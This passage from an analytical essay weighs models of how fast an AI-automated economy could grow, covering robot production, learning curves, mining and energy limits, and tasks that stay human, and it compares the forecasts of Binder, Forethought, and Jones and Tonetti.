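If production rises steadily from the 200,000 robots a year that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027, then doubles again in the fourth year, their plausible range gives a stock of 12 to 22 million robots after four years, and their clearly achievable range gives 4 to 7 million. Binder's 20 million is therefore at the optimistic end. It is more optimistic than it looks, because his model covers only the United States, while Denain and Rivière count the whole world. But they assume that people run the factories, and they leave out the help robots could give in building more robots.

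Gears and factories would be in short supply, but money would not. At $30,000 each, 20 million robots would cost $600 billion, less than 2% of the capital in Binder's tables.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

Everything so far holds technology fixed. Manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they produce more, and cheaper machines can multiply faster.

Let N be the number of machines, starting at 1. If the cost of a machine halves with every n doublings of N, its cost is N^(−1/n) times the original. Without depreciation, the growth rate is inversely proportional to cost. If it starts at g₀, then:

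dN/dt = g₀ × N^(1 + 1/n)

Each doubling then takes 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before. With n = 3, that factor is 0.794. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes nine and a half months, the third seven and a half and the fourth six. The tenth takes six and a half weeks and the twentieth less than five days. Adding up infinitely many of these ever-shorter doublings gives a finite time:

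1 / (1 − 0.794) = 4.8 years

After 4.8 years, the formula gives an infinite number of machines. Since that is impossible, at least one of its assumptions must fail earlier.

The assumption that a new machine starts work as soon as its owner has paid for it would probably fail first. With any fixed delay, the number of machines can't become infinite in a finite time, because the machines arriving today were bought with the finite earnings of an earlier date. Growth could still speed up, but much less. If the economy doubles in a year with an average delay of three and a half months, and costs then fall a thousandfold, the doubling time falls to about two and a half weeks, rather than the nine hours or so it would reach without a delay.

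The value of n matters a great deal before then. Forethought collected other studies' estimates of how many times production must double for costs to halve, and the last column applies the formula to each.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost | Source that Forethought cites | Years until the formula reaches infinity, if the first doubling takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|
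| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | Nagy and colleagues | 2 to 15 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | Nagy and colleagues | 2 to 4.1 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | Nagy and colleagues | 3.4 to 15 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | Nagy and colleagues | 3.4 to 7.7 |
| Whole economy | 3 | Bloom and colleagues | 4.8 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | Bloom and colleagues | 3.4 to 15 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | Bloom and colleagues | 1.03 |
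| Robots | 1 | ARK Invest | 2 |

From these, Forethought concludes that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubles.

The robot entry is the weakest in the table. It is a single figure from an investment firm that doesn't provide the raw data, and Forethought acknowledges that it has no trustworthy learning curve for robots. Even from a reliable figure, we could infer little about the economy as a whole, because robots are a small part of its capital. For growth to keep accelerating, buildings, machine tools and power stations also have to become cheaper. Forethought warns that any type of capital with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest.

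The other entries may not carry over to an economy that doubles in months. Bloom and colleagues studied how progress depends on research effort, so their figures apply here only if research grows as fast as production. In ordinary industries, production and research have both grown for decades, so it is hard to tell whether costs fell because firms produced more or because time passed. If time and research caused much of the fall, costs will drop less in a factory that doubles its output in six months than in one that takes ten years. Abundant AI researchers could make up some of the difference, but they would still have to wait for the results of physical experiments.

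Forethought also estimates how fast the number of robots could be doubling when it reaches the limit of what the Earth can support. If 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth powered robots that use 100 watts each, there could be 10^14 of them, a billion times the number built so far. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the learning curves give a doubling time at that limit of a few days in the conservative case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the most aggressive case.

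The last figure stretches the method far beyond its data, and all three ignore delays. Forethought relies more on biology for its upper limit of days or weeks. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks in good conditions, and fruit flies in days. These animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but they eat food that other organisms have already made, while an automated economy has to mine, refine and assemble everything itself.

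### Ore, oil and electricity

Growth can also slow because companies generally extract the best deposits first, so each additional tonne of metal or barrel of oil takes more equipment. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates this effect by raising the capital mining needs per unit of output and recalculating the growth rate. The table's starting case assumes emergency hours, with robots and computing paid for.

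| Capital needed per unit of output | Growth rate if only oil and gas are affected (per year) | Growth rate if all mining is affected (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 times | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 5 times | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 20 times | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Binder expects the capital needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc to double or triple over the first several doublings of the economy, and the capital needed to mine iron to rise by about half. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year.

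Copper shows how the estimate works. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the economy's capital would take about as much again. Today's ore contains roughly 0.5% copper. By the time the economy is five times its present size, miners would be digging ore with 0.25%, and would have to move twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. At ten times, the ore would be close to the more serious limit of about 0.1%, below which copper no longer forms separate mineral grains and could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract. However, aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, and the Earth's crust contains far more of it. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

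Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and 1,500 billion barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way. He writes in his main text that a fourfold expansion would nearly exhaust the oil, but by his figures even a threefold expansion would take 1,400 to 2,000 billion barrels. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal could last longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

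An economy that gave up fossil fuels would have to electrify. Using projected costs for 2030, Binder calculates these growth rates before construction delays:

| Energy supply | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Nuclear power | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Solar power with four hours of battery storage | 0.45 | 1.5 |

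An average delay of three and a half months lengthens the last two doubling times to about 1.6 and 1.8 years, so Binder describes the doubling time of an economy without fossil fuels as closer to two years than one.

His headline figures allow for much less. He doubles the capital needed for mining to cover both poorer ores and the switch to renewable energy, which lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70. Full electrification lowers it to 0.50 or less. The estimate of one doubling a year therefore fits an economy that still burns a lot of fossil fuel, and without better technology it could hold for only the first few doublings.

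Even the electrified rates may be optimistic. Binder acknowledges that four hours of storage can't keep a solar grid running overnight. He also assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel throughout the economy, which overstates the savings from electric furnaces. An economy that makes mostly metal and machinery has many of these furnaces. But the calculation also leaves out any improvement in solar panels, batteries or reactors beyond the 2030 projections, which seems very pessimistic for an economy with unlimited AI engineers.

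### Tasks that stay human

If people still have to do part of the work, the number of people could again limit growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most detailed version of this argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat production as a set of tasks that depend on one another like links in a chain, so the weakest links limit total output. In their simulations, automation speeds up growth for at least 75 years, but very slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060. Over the first 20 years, growth is on average about 0.2 percentage points a year higher.

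In their model, either machines or people can do a task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is less than one. Total output then takes this form:

Y = [(bK)^((σ−1)/σ) + (aL)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is capital and L is the workforce. The factors b and a measure how productive machines and people are at their tasks. Because σ is below one, the exponents inside the brackets are negative, so as capital grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and output approaches aL. An economy with any essential human task therefore has a ceiling on output that only more productive workers, a larger workforce or further automation can raise.

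Binder replies that the ceiling may be very high. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, giving it 20 times as many workers as before. Production can then grow 20-fold before that task needs more workers. He expects that someone will have found a way to automate the rest by then.

We can test this with the same kind of production function. Suppose an economy has 20 equally important tasks, all done by people, who are spread evenly across them. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks and become so plentiful that those 19 no longer limit output. The table shows the highest output the economy could reach, as a multiple of its original level.

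| Elasticity between tasks σ | Nobody can change jobs | Everyone moves to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

Binder's 20-fold expansion depends on people being able to change jobs, but not on substituting one task for another, because it is the lowest figure in the last column. If the last task were repairing high-voltage equipment and only today's electricians could do it, output couldn't grow at all under fixed proportions. If retraining could quadruple their number, output could grow fourfold.

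"One task in 20" also has to mean a twentieth of today's working time. If the remaining task takes up a fifth of people's working time today, output under fixed proportions can rise to at most five times its current level, or a little more than two doublings.

Growth can slow well before output reaches the ceiling. With σ = 0.5 and a fixed human workforce, the output-capital ratio is b × (1 − Y/M), where Y is output and M is the ceiling. If b is 0.87 per year and depreciation is 8%, as for Binder's economy at emergency hours, and everything is reinvested, capital and output both grow at 0.79 per year at first. When output is half of M, capital is growing at 0.36 per year but output at only 0.18, because a 1% increase in capital raises output by just 0.5%. Growth stops at about 91% of M. Under fixed proportions, growth continues at full speed until no spare workers are left.

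A 20-fold expansion is 4.3 doublings. With a half-year delay, Binder's transition model would reach it after roughly 9 to 12 years, depending on how much people save. Engineers would have that long to automate the last task before it stopped growth. That seems reasonable if the task is hard only because robots aren't yet dexterous enough, but the extra time may not help if the law reserves the task for people.

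However, the ceiling explains little of the difference between the two forecasts. Jones and Tonetti simulate three paths. In one, machines eventually do every task and income becomes infinite in finite time. In another, people always keep a small set of tasks, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people become more productive. The third is in between. Output per person is very similar on all three paths for the first 75 years, so a permanent set of human tasks can't be what makes growth slow during that time.

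Jones and Tonetti get slow growth because they assume that machines will keep taking over tasks gradually, as they have in the past. Binder starts after machines have taken over at least 19 tasks in 20. Either result could be right if its assumption holds. If AI spreads at the speed of earlier machines, the remaining human tasks will limit growth for decades. But if AI can soon do nearly everything, the historical pace is no longer a guide.

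Their historical evidence fits both views. They estimate that almost all the growth in US business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, so better machines for tasks already automated would have added very little on their own. This is a strong argument against expecting explosive growth from AI that does a few tasks extremely well, but it also implies that automating many more tasks quickly would have a large effect.

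The estimated pace is the least certain part of Jones and Tonetti's work. They asked ChatGPT what fraction of tasks machines performed in each industry at different dates. They call this the key "weak link" in their results, describe the paper as very preliminary and expect its numbers to change.

Maintenance and repair is hard to automate and makes up roughly 6% of the work in the fast-growing economy. If people had to keep doing all of it under fixed proportions, output could still grow about 17-fold, provided enough of them could become mechanics.
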